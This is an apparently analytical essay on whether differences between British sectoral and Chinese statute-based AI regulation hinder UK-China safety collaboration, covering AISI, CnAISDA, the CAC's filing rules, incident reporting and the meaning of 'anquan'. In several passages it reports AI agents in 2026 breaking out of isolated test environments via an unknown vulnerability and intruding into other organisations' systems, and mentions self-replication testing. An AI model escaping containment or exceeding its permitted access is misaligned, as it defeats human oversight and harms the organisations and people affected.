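# Do Regulatory Differences Between the UK and China Hinder AI Safety Collaboration?

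## What the question asks and who is involved

The question is whether differences in how Britain and China regulate artificial intelligence hinder collaboration between them on AI safety. Britain relies mainly on sectoral regulation, in which existing regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields. China practises statute-based regulation, meaning binding rules written for AI, in its case several narrower instruments rather than one general law. Regulatory divergence is the usual name for such differences in the legal form, scope, timing or purpose of rules. Both governments say they want to work with other countries on the dangers of AI. Safety collaboration means joint or coordinated work to understand and reduce harm from AI, from exchanging findings to signing binding agreements.

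On paper, the two countries already agree on much. In November 2023 both were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories resolved to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced models, but acknowledged that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". In February 2026 both endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which relies on voluntary measures. Their leaders have since described the goal in nearly the same words. China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, as the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa reported in *Трябва да гарантираме, че ИИ винаги ще е под човешки контрол* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary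 committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

They differ over the means. Xi promised better domestic laws, regulations and standards, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Asked by the committee about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government has set no timetable for a bill. This record supports two opposite readings. Perhaps countries with different laws can cooperate well, since these two keep endorsing the same texts. Or perhaps they endorse the same texts because the texts don't require them to change their laws, and their legal differences would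 become a problem under a more demanding agreement.

### Frontier AI, weights and evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley defined it by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and included certain narrow systems that could cause similar harm. An agreement about frontier AI therefore covers different systems as the technology advances, even if no one amends it.

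Such a model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and modify it, for instance to remove its safeguards. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the weights for others to download, modify and deploy, even if the training data stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives outsiders access only through a service it controls. A laboratory in London can therefore download and examine a Chinese open-weight model without permission from anyone in China, but it cannot do this with a closed one.

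An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers choose the tasks, set the conditions (which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, whether it can reach the internet), run the model and score the results. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that, in one British series of tests, the length of cyber task frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is more than a fivefold increase per year. Such a result means little without its conditions, because the same model scores differently with other tools or with its safeguards switched off. Two institutes therefore have to agree on procedure before they can compare results.

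### The bodies involved

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. It grew out of the Bletchley summit and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications. The department no longer oversees AISI. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up the department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the responsibilities that move to the Cabinet Office, the central ministry that supports the prime minister.

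AISI has expertise but no regulatory powers, and it sees unreleased models only when companies choose to show them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the American developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

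In the UK, the powers to regulate AI lie with regulators that Parliament created for other purposes. Four of them meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in 2020: Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety; the Competition and Markets Authority; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and the Financial Conduct Authority. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a policy of governing AI at the point of use, which leaves the development of frontier models outside the regulators' remit. The government elected in 2024 promised to close that gap but has not yet done so.

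In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services open to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy for AI, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy, the Ministry of Public Security handles policing, and the foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards and publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework.

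AISI's closest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that CnAISDA is prominently concerned with developing AI as well as making it safe. Britain built a new body inside government, whereas CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions with Tsinghua University in Beijing as its hub. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the Chinese name literally means "network". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the founding members include state-backed laboratories, government-affiliated think tanks and leading universities. Soon after the launch, the newsletter also reported that the association claimed government backing, but that no official had yet publicly confirmed it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How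 Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, nevertheless treat its emergence as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

AISI and CnAISDA are the two bodies most likely to collaborate, and neither makes or enforces rules. Regulatory differences can therefore affect them only indirectly, for example through what the law allows a developer to show them.

### Six kinds of collaboration

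"Collaboration" covers activities with very different requirements, and an obstacle to one may be irrelevant to another.

Exchanging published findings is the least demanding form of collaboration. Each side reads the other's papers and test results, and neither has to share anything that isn't already public. The 2025 international scientific report on AI safety built on this kind of exchange. About a hundred experts wrote it, with an advisory panel whose members came from thirty countries, including Britain and China, as Rachovitsa recounts in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*.

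Joint research goes further, because the partners work on a question neither has answered yet. They need money, permission from their employers and often visas, and they have to agree on who may see unpublished data and who owns the results. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia provides for research into emerging risks and may lead to staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

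In joint testing, two or more institutes evaluate the same model and compare results. Each needs access to the model, and all must follow a common procedure. They may also have to share the test questions. Good questions for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network are dangerous to circulate, and if they leak into training data, they no longer reliably measure what a model can do. An international network of safety institutes has run several joint exercises, and Rachovitsa notes that Britain co-led two of them.

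Common standards are written agreements on how to do something, such as how to test a safeguard or what a developer should document. They need technical bodies with the authority to negotiate them and, afterwards, regulators or companies willing to use them. The usual aim is interoperability, which means that results or procedures from one system can be used in another even if the laws differ. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on interoperable standards for AI security (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026).

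Incident notification means that one government or institute promptly tells another when something has gone wrong. In summer 2026, for example, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took actions that their operators had not intended. The incidents occurred in testing or development environments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported some. Narayan told Parliament that one agent used a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. To notify a foreign partner, officials need agreement on what counts as an incident, a contact, and the legal right to pass on what a company has told them in confidence. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders called for systems to share reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists neither Britain nor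 China among the signatories.

Binding agreements have the heaviest legal requirements. A state that signs a treaty has to be able to carry it out at home, which may require new legislation, and its partners will want a way to check that it does. LBC reported that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September 2026 for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree with the other G20 members in 2027, may or may not be binding.

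Partners do not have to work through these six in order. Two governments that would never let their scientists share a laboratory may still want to hear quickly about each other's accidents.

### When a difference hinders

Showing that differences between British and Chinese rules matter is much harder than listing them. It helps to ask whether the collaboration would happen, or happen sooner, if the rules matched and all else stayed the same, including alliances, export controls, official secrecy and commercial rivalry. Delay counts because a difference that makes two institutes spend a year getting legal advice has hindered them even if they eventually sign an agreement.

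Suppose that AISI and a Chinese laboratory want to test a closed Chinese model together before its release, but a Chinese rule with no British equivalent forbids developers to show unreleased models to foreign bodies. If China dropped the rule, nothing else changed, and the test went ahead, then the regulatory difference had been hindering the collaboration. If British security officials still refused to let AISI share its test questions, then the difference was not the obstacle, or at least not the only one.

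The example also shows that "matched" is ambiguous, since the rules would match if Britain adopted the ban too, and the joint test would still be blocked. The obstacle is the content of one country's rule rather than the difference between the two rules. Divergence itself does harm when, for example, the two countries define an incident so differently that a report from one is useless to the other, and either definition would serve if both used it. People who say that divergence hinders collaboration often mean both kinds of problem, but the first requires one country to relax a rule, while the second requires only coordination.

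The evidence has to be indirect, because nobody can observe a world in which British and Chinese rules match. It could include whether other pairs of countries with different rules manage to collaborate, or what people who have tried to collaborate say hindered them.

### The argument and its rivals

The claim that divergence hinders collaboration can be set out as an argument about any one of the six kinds:

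1. The British and Chinese rules differ in substance.
2. The difference touches something that this kind of collaboration needs.
3. No cheap workaround exists.
4. Therefore, divergence hinders this kind of collaboration.

The word "substance" in the first premise excludes cases where two countries require much the same thing through different instruments, such as a statute in one and a regulator's guidance in the other. The second premise has to be argued separately for each kind of collaboration, and it seems unlikely to hold for reading a published paper. Most of the practical dispute is about the third premise. Testers who cannot access a closed model may be able to use an open-weight one, and two bodies with different standards can draw up a table that translates between them. Whether such a workaround takes too much money or effort depends on how valuable the collaboration is.

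Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because some other obstacle might be enough to block the collaboration by itself. Matching the rules would then change nothing, so by the counterfactual test the divergence would not be a hindrance. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no other obstacle is already enough to block the collaboration. But if the rules and the politics would each be enough to stop a joint test, removing only one would leave the joint test blocked, and the counterfactual test would count neither as a hindrance. In such cases, it makes sense to also ask whether the divergence would begin to matter if the other obstacle went away.

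One rival claim contradicts that further premise and holds that security politics is the real obstacle. On this view, Britain and China hold back because each regards the other as a possible adversary, and making their AI rules identical would change little. British ministers have put security limits on the relationship in general. Before the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Beijing in January 2026, the UK government's *Prime Minister to promise a consistent, pragmatic partnership with China* described a policy of pursuing cooperation while "maintaining guardrails when it comes to our national security". When Xi and Burnham spoke in September, Xi said the two countries had more common interests than differences and named technology as one field for joint work. The subjects that Burnham's office said he had raised included domestic security, the war in Ukraine, Hong Kong and human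 rights, but not AI regulation, as Reuters reported in *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026). This is only weak support for the claim, since leaders on a first call seldom discuss regulatory detail. Britain's agreement with Canada is better evidence, because it allows sensitive reports on AI security to travel through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and China could not gain access to that channel by changing its AI law.

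The other rival claim is that difference is an asset, because different systems can learn from each other. In *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, Liu (2026) takes a similarly hopeful view of what the two countries could achieve with their combined strengths. If one country writes binding rules early and another waits and works through existing regulators, each can see how the other's choice turns out, which it could not learn from a partner that had made the same choice. People who hold this view can accept that the rules differ in substance but deny that the difference is a hindrance on balance. Their case is strongest for collaboration that consists of comparing experience, and weaker when two institutes want to test the same closed model next month and cannot get permission.

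## Sector regulators in the UK and binding measures in China

The British and Chinese rules differ in substance, as they would have to for divergence to hinder collaboration, but they differ much more just before a public launch than during training.

### Principles and voluntary tests in Britain

British AI policy still rests on a white paper, which states government policy but has no legal force. Rishi Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023. It sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. Ministers left existing regulators to apply these principles, and suggested that Parliament might later require the regulators to have "due regard" to them. No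 government has legislated for that duty.

When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether the bank treats its customers fairly. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask what personal data the model uses and whether a customer can contest an automated refusal. Neither regulator has much reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power station.

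AISI does ask that question, but it tests under voluntary agreements in which the developer can set conditions, and it cannot block a launch, whatever it finds. Its access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration barred testers outside the United States from American frontier models for a time, but Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that AISI's testing had resumed.

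In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour party pledged to back this arrangement with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the coming legislative programme, the new government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and ministers never introduced the bill.

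### What Parliament did in 2026

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill either. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does list a Regulating for Growth Bill, intended to reduce unnecessary regulation. The bill would provide powers for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision while some rules are relaxed or suspended. Sandboxes may help a hospital or a bank adopt AI, but they place no duty on frontier model developers.

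The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to a new British AI law, though it began with a different purpose. It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set binding security rules for energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, twelve regulators enforce these rules, each in its own sector. A minister defended the narrow scope in Parliament, saying "We regulate only where we must", as Westminster Brief reports.

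UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the bill cleared the Commons on 16 June. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and peers had to work out what a cyber law might do about AI. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covered generative AI models, according to an amendment paper from UK Parliament. Other peers wanted a "kill switch", a last-resort power for ministers to order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres. The government rejected this, arguing that blocking access in Britain would not stop anyone building or misusing the systems elsewhere, Mondaq (2026) reports.

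On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced plans to amend the bill. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would explore stronger protection for essential services and look at how organisations could report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, and that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident.

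A week later the government did table an amendment. Commentators disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish refusal. On this reading, if an energy company builds on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information once an incident has resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Providing information about near misses would stay voluntary. Miller's company sells monitoring for such agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. He also reports that when the minister was asked in the Commons debate in late November for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to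 write to the questioner. Secondary legislation and a consultation are still to come, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so Smith's account is best read as the most that ministers might do. On 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a far more drastic private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq, the bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, subvert or get round the human authorities. The bill would also have the state monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system, and commit Britain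 to seeking an international ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

Private members' bills seldom become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principle, and predicted that the bill would go little further. MPs seem not to have debated it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a 19 November debate secured by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

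In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government is holding back on legislation. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing. Asked whether a law could force them to, Reynolds answered that Britain might then lose access to the models, and that having rules with "no one to regulate" is as bad as having developers and no rules, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Smith cites some evidence for this worry from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. But Britain reached 7% without any frontier AI law, and the EU, which has a general AI law, is only four points higher. These figures suggest that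 an AI law may reduce access somewhat, but they do not show that a testing duty would drive developers away.

### The layers of Chinese regulation

Chinese AI rules have several levels of legal force. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes statutes, which rank highest. Bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below statutes but still bind companies. National standards are either mandatory or recommended, but recommended standards matter in practice when officials use them to judge applications. Guidance such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which catalogues risks, is not binding.

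China's main instrument is a departmental rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An earlier draft would have covered more development work.

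A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice this covers most general-purpose chatbots. The developer tests its own model and submits the results along with information on its training data and safeguards. The CAC's provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national office, and officials may question the model themselves. A provider that needs a filing cannot lawfully open its service to the public without one, so the filing works much like a licence. The CAC had recorded 302 such filings by the end of 2024.

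A technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks. Reviewers check the answers to a sample of at least 1,000, and 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history. This limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse all questions on sensitive subjects. A recommended national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

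Providers have other duties after launch. Since 1 September 2025, a departmental rule and a mandatory technical standard have required them to put visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Providers that discover illegal content must remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If officials inspect a service, Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, the rules for annotating that data, and how the algorithm works.

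China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also covers AI. A new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules, but by itself requires very little of developers. The same amendments raised the penalties for breaches of network security.

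China does not yet have a general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's healthy development. In May and November 2026, ministries said they were speeding up the work. Until such a law exists, its effect on foreign institutes can only be guessed at.

### How well the labels fit

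China has no single AI code, despite what the label "sectoral versus statute-based" suggests. Britain leaves AI to scattered regulators and general law, while China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative services and labels, each written in response to a particular use. Strictly speaking, the most important of these rules is not a statute, and the statute that does mention AI imposes hardly any concrete duties on developers. The Interim Measures themselves leave several departments to supervise generative AI within their own responsibilities, which is not far from the British white paper's idea.

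Many British laws bind AI companies without naming them. Data protection law applies to personal data in training sets, consumer law to misleading claims about products, and equality law to discriminatory hiring tools. If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill passes with its new clause, Britain will have a statutory provision on AI agents, perhaps before China has its general AI law.

The label is partly accurate, because a Chinese provider can read its duties in a document written for generative AI services, while a British developer has to work out which general laws apply. The Kidron amendment suggests that legislators were unsure too. The more useful distinction for collaboration is that developers in China must usually satisfy the state before launch, while those in Britain must do so only if the product belongs to a field such as medical devices, where approval is compulsory for other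 reasons.

### One model under both systems

The table follows a hypothetical company, first as a British developer serving the British public, then as a Chinese developer serving the Chinese public. The company trains a closed frontier model, uses it internally for some months and then launches it as a chatbot that can also act as an agent. Later, one of the company's agents breaks into a hospital's booking system, disrupts appointments and copies patient records.

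| Stage | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | The Information Commissioner's Office may demand information about personal data in the training set. No regulator has a general power to demand tests for dangerous capabilities. | Data protection law applies. Certain research, such as work on algorithms that can sway public opinion, needs ethics review. The Interim Measures do not apply while the public has no access. |
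| Before launch | AISI may request access. The developer may refuse. | The CAC requires a security assessment and a filing, and may question the model before it accepts the filing. |
| Public use | Regulators may demand information within their own fields, for example the Financial Conduct Authority from a bank that uses the model. There is no general duty to label AI output. | The CAC may demand an explanation of the training data and algorithm. The provider must label output and report illegal content that it discovers. |
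| Serious incident, under rules in force | The hospital must notify its sector's regulator within 72 hours if the disruption is significant, and the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours if the data breach puts people at risk. The developer has no separate duty to report as an AI developer. | Network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial CAC within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their supervising authority and the police. |
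| Serious incident, under the pending British bill | The first report is due within 24 hours. The government may gather information if someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. | No direct equivalent. A general AI law could add duties. |
| Stopping the service | No minister has a general power to switch a model off. Regulators may act against breaches of their own rules. | The CAC may order the provider to correct a breach and, in serious cases, to suspend the service. |

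The rows on launch show a substantive difference. A Chinese official sees test results for the chatbot before its public launch, whereas a British official sees them only if the company agrees. At the training stage the two systems are more alike than their reputations suggest, because neither makes the company prove to the state that a model is safe to use internally. The agents that caused alarm in summer 2026 acted in testing or development environments, before any launch. British and Chinese experts who wanted to work together on such incidents would mostly face the same regulatory gap.

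The example overstates Britain's power in one respect. Smith points out that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned.) The CAC mostly regulates companies that need the Chinese market and have their staff in China. A British regulator with the same powers would make demands of foreign companies that could launch elsewhere first, so copying China's filing rule would not give Britain China's influence over developers.

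### Which kinds of collaboration the mismatch affects

The difference between China's filing requirement and the UK's voluntary testing does not affect access to published findings, which researchers can read without permission. It also has little effect on joint research, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts laboratory work that does not provide services to the public. Article 6 encourages international exchange on an equal footing. Joint projects may face other barriers, including Chinese export controls, but those do not result from this difference.

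Joint testing of a closed model is harder. The CAC holds the documents from the filing process, while AISI has whatever companies choose to show it. CnAISDA, the more natural partner for AISI, has no power to obtain the CAC's files. This mismatch makes it awkward to find the right counterpart, but removing it would not be enough to allow joint testing. If Britain introduced compulsory filing and nothing else changed, AISI and CnAISDA would still need the developer's consent, or a legal way to proceed without it, before they could examine an unreleased model together.

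The regulatory difference matters more for common standards. AISI issues no approvals, so a British developer would gain nothing from it by meeting a Chinese standard, and a good report from AISI would not exempt anyone from the CAC's assessment. This divergence is a burden on companies, which may have to test twice because neither authority has a formal way to accept the other's result. Interoperability can reduce the duplication. For instance, the two sides could agree on how to run a particular cyber test and leave each authority to decide what to do with the score.

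China requires incident notification within four hours and the UK within 72, or 24 if the British bill passes, but this is probably the least important difference between their notification rules. The time limits start only when someone notices an incident, and a security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. Definitions matter more. China's deadlines apply to cybersecurity incidents above a threshold of seriousness, while the proposed British power depends on loss of control over an agent. An agent that escaped from a test environment and did no damage might meet neither condition, though a foreign safety institute would want to hear about it.

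The British bill also contains a more direct obstacle. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which would exclude China. If this becomes law, a British official who learns through the bill's reporting system that an agent is attacking hospitals may be unable to pass the details to Beijing by that route. The rule would hinder collaboration, but not because British and Chinese regulations differ. China would still be excluded if it adopted the British bill word for word, because the list reflects whom Britain trusts with security information.

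Gaps in both countries' laws would make a binding agreement harder to implement. A treaty does not change British domestic law by itself, so Britain would probably need an Act of Parliament to make developers comply. China could start from the Interim Measures, but would need new rules if the treaty covered models that never reach the public. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt four guardrails, including prompt incident reporting by developers and checks by independent experts, as Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* describes. British law does not yet impose either as a general duty on frontier developers, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how Britain would carry out its own proposal.

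### Powers to compel and freedom to share

One objection to the British arrangement is that a tester relying on developers' voluntary cooperation makes a poor partner. AISI cannot promise a Chinese institute access to a model, because the developer may refuse, and it cannot promise to share its findings, because companies show it their models in confidence. A partner with legal powers could at least say what it could deliver. On this view, the difference between the two systems hinders joint testing, and a British statute would help.

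The counterargument is that informality makes exchange easier. AISI's scientists can discuss how to design a test, or how to stop a model from cheating on one, without asking a regulator to recognise a foreign certificate. Companies may speak more frankly to a body that cannot fine them. CnAISDA is not an enforcement agency either, so staff from the two bodies can meet as researchers without having to approve each other's regulatory decisions.

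The reply is persuasive for methods and published results, but much less persuasive for the findings that matter most in an emergency, such as the discovery that a particular unreleased model can defeat its safeguards. Those findings depend on a company's secrets, and AISI's informal status gives it no right to disclose them. AISI also isn't informal in the way a university laboratory is, because it belongs to the Cabinet Office and works on national security.

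The law in both countries suggests that the power to compel information comes with limits on sharing it, which the objection overlooks. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets Chinese officials demand an account of a model's training data and algorithm, but it also requires those who take part in assessments and inspections to keep state and commercial secrets confidential. The British bill would let the government gather information about AI incidents but would narrow the list of countries that may receive it. Companies and security services accept compulsory disclosure more readily when the law restricts where the information can go.

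Giving AISI statutory powers could therefore help it learn more about frontier models but make it less free to discuss them with CnAISDA. To avoid this, Parliament would have to add an exception, such as one letting AISI warn any foreign government about a dangerous behaviour without revealing the model's weights or the developer's trade secrets. China would need a matching exception to its own confidentiality duties before it could send similar warnings to the UK.

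## What each country counts as an AI safety risk

One argument against collaboration is that British and Chinese institutes are looking for different dangers. If so, exchanging warnings would achieve little, even with legal permission. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, makes this argument about the United States and China. It argues that Americans fear technology escaping human control while the Chinese fear it escaping the order of state and society, so the two sides enter talks using one word for different threats. If the same is true of Britain and China, they meant partly different things by the declarations they both endorsed.

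This argument holds only if the two meanings have too little in common to support any joint work.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", which English speakers usually use for protection from accidents, and "security", which they usually use for protection from hostile people. It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, network security and national security. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), "Safety" in the English title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's English name both translate anquan. When AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, a Chinese reader could easily have missed the change, because both names are ordinarily translated the same way.

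Because the word is so broad, Chinese officials can put very different things on one list. The risks that TC260 considers inherent in AI include faulty chips, stolen model weights and "some countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. British officials would call the last trade policy. Wang Lihong of the CAC named five AI security challenges in September 2026, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. One was that advanced models had broken out of test environments and into real systems. Another was "technological hegemony", under which Wang included export controls and misleading test reports that other countries produce to discredit Chinese models.

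That last complaint could affect AISI directly. If AISI published a poor result for a Chinese model, officials who share Wang's view might see it as an attack on Chinese industry rather than a safety finding. Chinese negotiators could also refuse to discuss escaping models unless chip controls were on the agenda too. Both would hinder collaboration, but the cause would be distrust and bargaining, which could arise even if officials agreed on what a sandbox escape is.

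### Political content in Chinese rules

China's binding rules are the strongest evidence that the two countries mean different things by AI safety. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers of public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or split the country. TC260's 2024 document on pre-launch assessment turned such requirements into a list of 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates core socialist values, also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that must be reliable, such as medical advice.

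*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and labour concerns. AISI has no reason to help control political content, but a joint project would not require it to, because a Chinese institute could leave the political questions out of a shared test.

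The contrast also arises partly from comparing AISI, a British research institute, with the CAC, a Chinese regulator. Britain has a content regulator too. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom makes online services deal with illegal material such as terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. A large difference remains even between the two regulators, because British law does not protect the governing party from criticism.

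Political content can still make shared test results hard to interpret. If a Chinese laboratory tells AISI that its model gave acceptable answers to 96% of safety questions, AISI can't tell whether the failures were political jokes or instructions for making poison. The laboratory can easily solve this by reporting its results by category.

### AISI's focus before and after its new name

In November 2023, ministers gave the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) four subjects to work on: capabilities that people could misuse, including for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on society; the safety and security of AI systems themselves; and loss of control over them. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a team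 on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

AISI continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. Two months later, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

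The new name brought AISI closer to one half of anquan, protection from hostile people. AISI also said it was not interested in speech, which moved it further from the part of anquan that the CAC polices most closely. As a result, its list of dangers is much shorter than China's. This difference doesn't hinder collaboration if most of the dangers on AISI's list are also on China's, and the number that appear on both has grown since 2024.

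### Three versions of the Chinese framework

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated aims included promoting consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and research institutes, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English copy from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Version 1.0 concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and risks in its use, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares Version 1.0 to a declaration of goals and principles. But it did mention the extreme scenario of an AI that develops self-awareness and escapes human control, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* judged its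 treatment of frontier risks substantial.

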